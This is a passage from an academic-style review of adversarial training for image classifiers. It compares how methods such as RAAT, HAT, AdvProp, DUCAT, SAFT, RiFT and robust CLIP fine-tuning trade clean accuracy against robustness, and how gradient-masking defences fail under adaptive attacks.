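Researchers disagree about how to treat images close to the decision boundary. The methods GAIRAT and MAIL make these images count for more in training, while MMA in effect does the opposite by adapting each image's budget to its distance from the boundary. In figures collected in *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al.), all three reach only 37% to 40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging, which averages the weights from many points in training, reaches 49.9%. Its clean accuracy is 83.5%, which is higher than GAIRAT's and MAIL's but two points below MMA's.

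Budgets set per image can also produce false robustness. Customized adversarial training adapts both the budget and the label to each image. In Levi and Kontorovich's tests, it had 89.6% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under PGD but only 34.8% under AutoAttack, a large drop that is typical of gradient masking.

Wang and colleagues tested whether images near the boundary need strong attacks. They defined a boundary sample as a training image that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can flip. When they weakened the attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removed it, robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images sharply reduced robust accuracy. Using the weak attack on boundary samples also improved clean accuracy. This is good evidence that ordinary adversarial training attacks some images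 more strongly than it needs to.

Their method, RAAT, attacks boundary samples at 0.8/255 and adds a second measure:

1. Make two randomly shifted or flipped copies of an image and attack both.
2. Blend the attacked copies, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other.
3. Penalise the network if its answer on the blend differs from the same 70:30 blend of its answers on the two unattacked copies.

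The aim is for the network's internal signals to change gradually with the image, as long as the final answer stays the same. Wang and colleagues think ordinary adversarial training suppresses these changes too much and makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated.

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10. Consistency training, an earlier method, trains the network to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of the same image but doesn't weaken any attacks.

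| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% |

RAAT improves the trade-off slightly, beating ordinary adversarial training on both measures. It raises the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, but that is still more than 11 points below the clean accuracy of Hou and Liu's normally trained ResNet-18. The wide network gains almost no clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, RAAT beats consistency training by less than 0.3 points on both measures, which is about the size of the variation between runs. However, Wang and colleagues found that each part of RAAT helped when tested separately.

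*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also varies the budget and training target for each image, using single-step attacks. It attributes the trade-off mainly to images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. RAAT makes no special change for misclassified images, so the two ideas might work together.

### Helper examples

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary further from some images than the perturbation budget requires. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is designed to prevent these excessive margins. It creates a "helper" example by moving an image beyond its attacked version, then gives the helper a wrong label taken from a normally trained network. Training on the helper makes the boundary less likely to move further out.

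RobustBench has two pairs of entries in which both networks have the same architecture and use a million synthetic images. In each pair, one network was trained with HAT and the other comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. For PreActResNet-18, the HAT network has 86.9% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 56.7% for the other network. For WideResNet-28-10, it has 88.2% and 61.0%, compared with 87.3% and 60.7%. The HAT networks are more accurate on both measures, though other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

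The results without extra data are mixed. Levi and Kontorovich report that on CIFAR-10, HAT had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and 2.7 points lower robust accuracy. On SVHN, its clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 6.8 points higher.

### When attacked images improve clean accuracy

Training on weak attacks can raise clean accuracy above that of normal training if the network doesn't need to be robust. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed this on ImageNet in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, using a method called AdvProp. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using their average and spread across the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so a mixed batch gives poor estimates for both.

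AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images but shares all other weights between them. It drops the layers for attacked images at test time. With attack budgets between 1/255 and 4/255 during training, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a re-implementation of AdvProp gained 0.8 points on a ResNet-50.

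The separate layers matter a lot. Training the smaller EfficientNet-B3 only on images attacked at 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning on clean images then brought its accuracy back to within 0.2 points of normal training. With the same procedure, EfficientNet-B7 ended up 0.3 points above normal training.

AdvProp's robustness at 8/255 is probably close to zero. Xie and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult images, which are not attacks designed to fool the network. The attacks used in training also target a version of the network with different normalisation layers from the version people use, so the version people use is never trained to resist attacks on itself.

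### Training for many budgets at once

Hou and Liu's main proposal is a threat-conditional network (TCN), which takes the attack budget ε as a second input. A small added module converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal signals, F(x):

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

During training, the attack budget ε varies at random between 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and the network always receives the correct value as an input. One version, a ResNet-18 trained equally often at each budget, has 92.08% clean accuracy and 43.45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. These figures would be exceptionally good for an ordinary ResNet-18, but they aren't directly comparable because the network's ε input was 0 for the clean images and 8/255 for the attacked ones. The robust accuracy was also measured with 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

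A defender usually doesn't know which images an attacker has altered. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their network needs the threat level as an input and leave the case of an unknown level to future work. They do test a fixed setting, using a version trained on more clean images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TCN set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| TCN set to 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% |
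| TCN set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |

With the setting fixed at 8/255, TCN looks better than ordinary adversarial training on both measures until it is tested with AutoAttack, where its robust accuracy is 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for ordinary training. The AutoAttack results contradict the paper's claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best ordinary network at every budget. Ordinary training at 4/255 does better than the fixed TCN on both measures, with 88.5% clean and 26.8% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-28-10 version of TCN does worse still, with 24.5% under AutoAttack compared with 37.5% for ordinary training.

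Varying the perturbation budget during training without giving the network its value resulted in 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% accuracy under PGD. Both figures fall between those for training with fixed budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

### Giving attacked images their own classes

Some researchers think the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy arises from forcing clean and attacked images into the same class. Levi and Kontorovich double the number of classes, so that CIFAR-10 has both "cat" and "attacked cat", and likewise for each of the other classes. At test time, either cat class counts as "cat". They argue that more classes with simpler boundaries can be easier to learn than fewer classes with complicated ones.

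Their WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.0% clean accuracy, 0.4 points below the same architecture after normal training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.1%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, the method's clean accuracy of 96.9% matched normal training, and its robust accuracy was 40.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lost 4.1 points of clean accuracy and had 18.2% robust accuracy.

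The weight on the attacked classes controls the balance on CIFAR-10:

| Weight on attacked classes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 92.6% | 45.9% |

At the two lowest weights in the table, clean accuracy is higher than the 95.4% from normal training. If the robust accuracies are right, this is a much better trade-off than a smaller budget offers. There is some reason to doubt them, because robust accuracy at the default weight of 1 falls from 54.6% under PGD to 40.1% under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training loses only about three points between the two attacks.

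*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called DUCAT, which gives each class a "dummy" partner and divides the training label's weight between the two. The original class gets more weight for clean images, and the dummy class gets more for attacked ones. A version with completely separate labels did very well under PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. With divided labels, a ResNet-18 reached 88.8% clean accuracy and 58.6% under AutoAttack, respectively about 6 and 12 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

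Much of that robustness was an artifact of the attacks used to measure it. An ordinary attack lowers the score of the true class, which tends to push a picture of a cat into the dummy cat class, so the network's output is still "cat". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that lowers the scores of both cat classes together, giving more weight to whichever is higher. This attack cut DUCAT's robust accuracy from 58.6% to 29.5%, well below the 46.7% that ordinary adversarial training achieves under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it cut DUCAT's robust accuracy from 25.2% to 10.6%.

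Yu and colleagues attacked only DUCAT networks, so they haven't refuted Levi and Kontorovich's result. Levi and Kontorovich also evaluated their defence more carefully, using an attacker that knew the rule for merging the classes. Robust accuracy was 40.1% against this attacker, compared with 50.3% against one that didn't know the rule. But the two defences are similar enough that the 40.1% needs testing with Yu and colleagues' newer attack.

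### Moving along the trade-off or improving it

The table compares each method with ordinary adversarial training or, for HAT, with the matching leaderboard entry. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for DUCAT, whose figure is for the dummy-aware attack.

| Method and network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4/255, ResNet-18 | +4.4 | −4.5 |
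| TCN fixed at 8/255, ResNet-18 | +3.4 | −6.0 |
| Customized budgets, WideResNet-34-10 | +4.5 | −16.7 |
| DUCAT, ResNet-18 | +5.9 | −17.2 |
| Separate attacked classes, WideResNet-34-10 | +9.9 | −11.4 |
| RAAT, ResNet-18 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| HAT with synthetic images, PreActResNet-18 | +3.3 | +0.4 |

Making the attacks milder for every image raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Relaxing the training selectively, as RAAT and HAT do, can improve this trade-off, but by far less than the 9 to 11 points of clean accuracy that separate these kinds of robust network from normal ones. Using separate classes for attacked images is the only approach here that comes close to a normal network's clean accuracy with substantial robustness, but its robustness is the least certain.

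Using a normally trained network to help train the robust one may be more promising. Levi and Kontorovich also list LBGAT, which keeps the robust network's outputs close to those of a normal one, at 88.2% clean and 52.9% robust accuracy. Generalist, which repeatedly combines the weights of a normal and a robust learner during training, has 91.0% and 52.9%. Both have higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, and their clean accuracy is 3.1 and 5.9 points higher, respectively.

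## Can fine-tuning keep the accuracy of a standard network?

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning can raise a robust network's clean accuracy by up to two percentage points without making it less robust, but the network remains 7 to 12 points below a normally trained one. Fine-tuning an accurate network to make it robust loses about 7 to 14 points of clean accuracy, except in one experiment that lost none but reached only 11% robust accuracy at 8/255. All the networks in this section are dense.

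### Making an accurate network robust

Adversarial fine-tuning might preserve clean accuracy if small changes to a normal network's weights were enough to make it robust. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 normally for 200 epochs and then adversarially for only ten. During those ten epochs, the learning rate started low, rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly. Starting low should preserve what the network learned from clean images, and the quick fall leaves it little time to overfit to adversarial ones.

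The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD. The first two CIFAR-10 results are for a slightly deeper network, and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50.

| Dataset and attack budget | Normal training | Full adversarial training | Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.0% / 0% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 88.2% / 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82% / 0% | 62% / 20.5% | 68.2% / 23.3% |
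| ImageNet, 2/255 | 76.0% / 0.1% | 68.0% / 45.0% | 69.5% / 43.0% |

Fine-tuning beat full adversarial training on clean accuracy every time, but it still lost about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100 compared with a standard network. The gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because the full adversarial training used as the baseline didn't stop early. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy from a much smaller ResNet-18.

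The short schedule probably works much like early stopping. Jeddi and colleagues compared six schedules that differed in how long they held each learning rate. Holding each rate longer made the network more robust on training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

Fine-tuning also worked better with a better starting network. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a huge collection of extra images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Its clean accuracy was 1.5 points below that of the normal ResNet-50 in the table, but the normal network wasn't trained on the extra images. The proper baseline is the pretrained network before fine-tuning, which is probably more accurate than the normal one. The attack budget was also half the usual 4/255.

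In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked how robust a network can become without losing clean accuracy. They fine-tuned standard networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using an attack that changed only the most influential pixels. They weakened the attack over the first 50 epochs and used only clean images for the last ten.

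A ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 93.7% to 93.8%. Its robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.0% to 64.9% at a perturbation size of 2/255, but only from 5.6% to 10.9% at 8/255. A ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 2.7 points of robust accuracy at 8/255.

Even the 10.9% accuracy under attack is probably too high. The attack took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the budget, so it could change a pixel by the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Stronger versions of PGD usually reduce a normal network's accuracy to nearly 0%, but this one left it at 5.6%. The method looks more useful for images that nobody has attacked. On images with random noise, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 75.9%.

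### Raising the attack budget gradually

Adversarial fine-tuning can fail badly when a network has to learn a new task at the same time. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned normally pretrained networks to recognise more specialised classes, such as aircraft models or dog breeds. In their first experiments, with two vision transformers and five datasets, training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and in some cases to below 5%.

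The attacks seem to delay learning of the new task. At 4/255, accuracy started to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech (a dataset of varied objects), around epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays came with larger accuracy losses.

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and then steadily raises the budget to its target. The table shows the clean and robust accuracy of Swin, one of the transformers, with each network tested at its target budget.

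| Dataset | Fixed at 4/255 | Rising to 4/255 | Fixed at 8/255 | Rising to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 4.2% / 2.7% | 69.2% / 22.4% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% | 13.2% / 5.6% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Caltech | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% | 68.9% / 38.1% | 80.3% / 38.7% |
| Dogs | 61.9% / 26.9% | 72.7% / 24.3% | 46.1% / 11.1% | 60.5% / 8.7% |

The schedule greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy on aircraft and cars, where fixed budgets did worst. On Caltech it raised clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points and barely changed robustness. On dogs it raised clean accuracy but lost more than two points of robust accuracy, so part of that gain is the familiar trade-off between the two.

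On Caltech at 4/255, the schedule recovered about 5.5 points of an accuracy loss of at least 10, leaving roughly 4.5 or more. It still suggests a useful form of moderate adversarial training, in which the attacks are mild only at the start.

Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge networks by "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. Their schedule improved this average in every case in the table. However, the average includes clean accuracy and accuracy under weak attacks, so it can rise even when robustness at the target budget falls, as happened on dogs.

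### SAFT: updating only 5% of the weights

Adversarial fine-tuning might lose clean accuracy partly because it changes more weights than it needs to. Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT) freezes about 95% of a network's weights. Wang and colleagues, who introduced SAFT in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, first measured how much each weight takes part in adversarial training, using the size of its gradient on attacked images. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size in ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.2 million weights, and 43.2% in a ResNet-50.

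SAFT has three steps:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and give each weight θᵢ a saliency score, its average gradient size on attacked images: sᵢ = E[ |∂L(f(x + δ; θ), y) / ∂θᵢ| ].
2. Make a mask m with a 1 for the 5% of weights with the highest scores and a 0 for the rest.
3. Train adversarially with the update θ ← θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L), where η is the learning rate.

SAFT doesn't prune any weights. If only one of the five weights used earlier (0.80, −0.05, 0.31, −0.62 and 0.02) may change, and the second has the highest score, SAFT might move it from −0.05 to 0.04. All five weights would still be non-zero, so the sparsity would be 0%. Magnitude pruning at 40% sparsity would have deleted that weight.

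The next table shows results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 after 40 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no adversarial fine-tuning | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| All weights | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| All weights, with TRADES | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| SAFT, with TRADES | 87.00% | 41.04% |

Freezing most of the weights, as SAFT does, did not protect clean accuracy. SAFT lost 13.7 points, compared with 11.2 for full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change. With TRADES, SAFT still lost 9.3 points of clean accuracy, slightly less than full fine-tuning, and was slightly less robust. With MART, a training loss that emphasises misclassified images, SAFT was worse than full fine-tuning by 5.2 points on clean accuracy and 4.2 points under AutoAttack.

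Changing even fewer weights didn't help either. Clean accuracy was 81.5% when SAFT updated 1% of the weights and 82.7% when it updated 7%. If needless changes to the other weights caused the loss, the 1% version should have kept the most accuracy.

The likely reason is that the selected weights matter for clean images too. Setting them to zero in a network trained with SAFT reduced clean accuracy from 82.6% to 30.6% and robust accuracy under PGD from 44.4% to 6.2%. Zeroing a random 5% of weights reduced them only to 76.4% and 39.9%.

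### Are these weights special?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether any 5% of the weights would work. They trained ViT-B with the same budget, schedule and random seed, but chose the weights in different ways.

| How the 5% was chosen | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.3% | 11.9% |
| Largest weights | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.3% | 25.4% |
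| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.6% | 44.4% |

The differences are large enough to show that the choice matters, but they might be smaller if the other selections had been trained with their own learning rates.

The choice of weights depends little on the attack, since selections made with PGD, the C&W attack and AutoAttack shared 83% to 92% of their weights. It depends more on timing, since only about 56% of the original selection would still have qualified by the tenth epoch. Updating the mask during training might therefore improve the results, but the researchers have not tried this.

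Only 5.3% of the largest 5% of weights were also in SAFT's selection, about as many as chance would give. A weight's size is therefore a poor predictor of its role in adversarial training. This is consistent with the results of HYDRA and HARP, which did better at high sparsity by learning which weights to keep instead of keeping the largest.

SAFT's clearest benefit is that it used about 15% less peak memory than updating every weight, though it took just as long. It also did better than LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA reached 79.5% clean accuracy and 38.6% under AutoAttack. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off "itself is not eliminated", and that SAFT usually has lower clean accuracy than full adversarial fine-tuning.

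Networks lost even more clean accuracy with SAFT in other experiments. A smaller transformer, ViT-S, lost 16.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SAFT and 11.4 with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B lost 23.5 points with SAFT and 22.0 with full fine-tuning.

### RiFT: restoring accuracy to a robust network

Zhu and colleagues designed Robustness Critical Fine-Tuning (RiFT) to recover clean accuracy in an adversarially trained network. They assume that some layers contribute little to robustness and can be trained further on clean images without making the network less robust.

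1. Measure how much each layer matters. Find the change to the layer's weights, up to 10% of their overall size, that most increases the loss on attacked images. The increase is the layer's "module robust criticality".
2. Freeze every layer except the one with the lowest criticality, and fine-tune that layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Mix the old and new weights: θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new. Choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

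For example, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.40 and α is 0.7, its final value is 0.37. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

A network's robustness depends much more on some layers than on others. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer added 0.09 to the loss on attacked images and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The worst change to another layer added 12.94 to the loss and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, to almost zero.

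The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after RiFT | Clean gain, CIFAR-100 | Clean gain, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46% / 53.63% | 83.44% / 53.65% | +1.64 | +1.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23% / 55.31% | 85.41% / 55.34% | +2.21 | +1.58 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% / 55.40% | 87.89% / 55.41% | +2.21 | +2.53 |

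These gains came with no measurable loss of robustness, which is rare among the methods covered so far. They support the theoretical idea that equally robust networks can differ in clean accuracy. But they are small compared with the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The ResNet-18 is still 11.7 points below Hou and Liu's normally trained one, so RiFT recovered about a seventh of the gap. The wide network is still about 7 points below the 95% that Zhu and colleagues report for normal training.

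The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used test images to choose which fine-tuned weights to keep. RiFT added less clean accuracy to networks trained with stronger methods. On CIFAR-10, it added only 0.3 points to a network trained with TRADES, but 1.5 points to one trained with SCORE.

Choosing the right layer to fine-tune protects robustness but barely changes clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the last layer, the most critical layer or the whole ResNet-18 also gave about 83.4% to 83.6% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Fine-tuning the five least critical layers together raised clean accuracy to 83.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 52.4%, so layers that are harmless to change individually can reduce robustness when changed together.

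In theory, the criticality score caps the damage fine-tuning can do, because no change within the 10% limit can raise the loss by more than the score. But RiFT doesn't enforce the 10% limit during fine-tuning, so in practice the protection comes from the third step, which checks robustness directly.

Nobody has shown that RiFT's gains would add to those from pruning. Both methods rely on parts of the network that aren't needed for robustness. If pruning has already removed much of this spare capacity, RiFT may have less left to use.

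### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

RiFT has to protect robustness because training on clean images can reduce it. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked this process across 231 models in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), using seven ways of fine-tuning a vision transformer. None of the models had any defence, and the PGD attack had a budget of only 1/255.

Their main finding is that robustness rises with clean accuracy early in fine-tuning, then peaks and declines. On Caltech-256, which has 256 object classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after 400 updates and ended at about 10%. The researchers think the network first adapts what it has already learned and later picks up features that are useful but easy to attack.

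The decline was gentler on CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap with the pretraining data, than on tasks that require fine distinctions, such as identifying bird species. It also depended on which weights were updated. To compare methods, the researchers plotted each one's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy and measured the area under the curve (larger is better). On CIFAR-10, updating only the bias terms (constants added to a layer's signals) scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for updating everything. On bird species, the best method trained small modules inserted between layers and scored 0.15, compared with 0.09 for updating everything.

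Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that updating more weights makes a network rely on more fragile features. The argument doesn't work, because in their example of full fine-tuning the update doubles every weight of a linear classifier, which leaves all its answers unchanged. Their experiments are better evidence, but against perturbations of 8/255 all these undefended networks would probably score close to zero.

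### Robust vision-language encoders

Researchers now often apply adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million images with captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class whose description, such as "This is a photo of a dog", has the most similar embedding. It can therefore classify images from datasets it was never trained on (zero-shot classification). The original CLIP is a natural standard baseline for the fine-tuned versions.

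The simplest robust version, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder to label attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. FARE needs no labels because it trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding as the clean one. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, introduced AdvFLYP, which matches attacked web images with their captions, much as CLIP's original training did with clean images. They trained and tested all of these encoders at an attack strength of 1/255.

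| Encoder | Mean clean accuracy, 14 datasets | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with embedding penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The embedding penalty penalizes fine-tuning for moving an attacked image's embedding away from the one the original CLIP gives it or from the clean image's embedding. It recovered 3.2 of the 7.8 points of clean accuracy that AdvFLYP had lost, without reducing robustness. A second penalty, on changes in how well images match captions, made the encoder more robust but lost some of the recovered clean accuracy.

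FARE's clean accuracy is within 2.6 points of the original CLIP's, but FARE is much less robust than AdvFLYP. All of these encoders were also tested against a much weaker attack than the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier were. At a perturbation size of 4/255, AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack falls to about 4%. *Robustness in Both Domains*, a 2025 paper on making both of CLIP's encoders robust, also finds that robust CLIP models lose some clean accuracy on image classification.

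One encoder did beat the original CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures. PMG-AFT, which adds a penalty for departing from CLIP's predictions, scored 61.7%, compared with CLIP's 59.8%. But it was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels and the original CLIP wasn't. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, PMG-AFT scored lower than CLIP, at 12.3% compared with 29.7%.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its method is also called SAFT but is unrelated to the sparse one. It attacks a picture's average match with five descriptions of the class written by a language model, rather than its match with one fixed phrase. Across 15 datasets, the main version had 55.3% clean accuracy, 2.6 points more than the CLIP model in the comparison.

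Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned that CLIP model on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, which seems to have damaged its performance elsewhere. Xing and colleagues tested the same size of encoder on 13 of the same datasets. On those 13, the original CLIP averages 65.6%, the fine-tuned CLIP 53.7% and the robust encoder 56.4%. The robust encoder is about 9 points below the original CLIP, although differences between the two test set-ups could account for some of that gap.

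The two papers also disagree about the robustness of TGA-ZSR, a method that uses text to guide the encoder's attention. Both tested it with AutoAttack at 1/255. Zhang and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 28.9%, but Xing and colleagues report 0.07%, even though their version scored 37.9% under PGD. The two groups trained it on different images, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Gradient masking in one version or a fault in one of the tests could explain it. The cause also matters for the semantic-aware method, which uses TGA-ZSR's training loss.

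## Which methods lose almost no accuracy, and does their robustness hold up?

The two robust systems with the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard each combine a robust network with a normal one. Their robustness has held up against attacks designed for them, but they are about 3.3 points less accurate on clean images than the normal network they contain. Other methods, which make a network's internal signals sparse, seem to add robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, but most or all of that added robustness has disappeared under stronger attacks.

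### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

Gradient masking can leave PGD with gradients that are zero, random or accurate only over a tiny distance, so the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist.

Activation sparsity often causes this problem, but ordinary pruning usually doesn't. Pruning removes the same weights for every picture, so the network's gradients remain useful. Activation sparsity zeroes different signals in a layer depending on the picture, and sometimes on chance.

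Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, used chance. Each layer makes r random draws from its signals, favouring large ones, and zeroes every signal that it never draws. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the formulas. A signal hⱼ has probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ| in each draw, and if it survives, its new value is:

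hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ)

For the signals 4, 3, 2 and 1 with five draws, the largest is kept 92% of the time and scaled up to 4.34, while the smallest is kept 41% of the time and scaled up to 2.44. Each signal keeps its original value on average, which should protect clean accuracy. The method also works on an already trained network without fine-tuning.

The randomness gives an attacker a different gradient on every run, but the attacker can run the network many times and average the gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe this as a standard technique called expectation over transformation. They also note that Athalye and colleagues had already attacked stochastic activation pruning in 2018.

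### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed a defence that masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest signals and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the signals (0.52, 0.50, 0.10) become (0.52, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture changes the signals to (0.51, 0.52, 0.10), the output jumps to (0, 0.52, 0). Such jumps happen throughout the network, so a gradient measured at one point is useless a very short distance away.

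According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the designers claimed that this change lost almost no clean accuracy. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 13.1% for a normally trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated without rising reliably. They then averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture before each step, which smoothed out the fluctuations. After 100 such steps, robust accuracy was 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for the normal one. Adversarial training without this defence gives a ResNet-18 about 47% under AutoAttack, so the added sparsity destroyed nearly all the robustness.

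Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists a different k-winners-take-all network, a DenseNet-121, with 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger evaluation, which included 30 restarts of AutoAttack's gradient-free component, lowered the latter to 7.40%.

Tramèr and colleagues examined this defence and 12 others. The designers of nearly all 13 had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that every defence was substantially less robust than reported. No single attack worked against all of them, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual defence than for an ordinary network.

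### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a different kind of activation sparsity to networks that had already had adversarial training. It replaces unremarkable signals with their average instead of with zero:

1. Freeze the weights and run the training images through the network once. For each channel, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the signals that enter each activation function (the simple non-linear step after a layer).
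2. Replace a signal a with μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Try several values of α and choose one that improves robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.4 and α is 0.25, the threshold is 0.1. Every signal between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.5, while a signal of 0.65 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that signals near the mean are so common that they carry little information about a particular picture, but an attacker can still exploit small changes in them.

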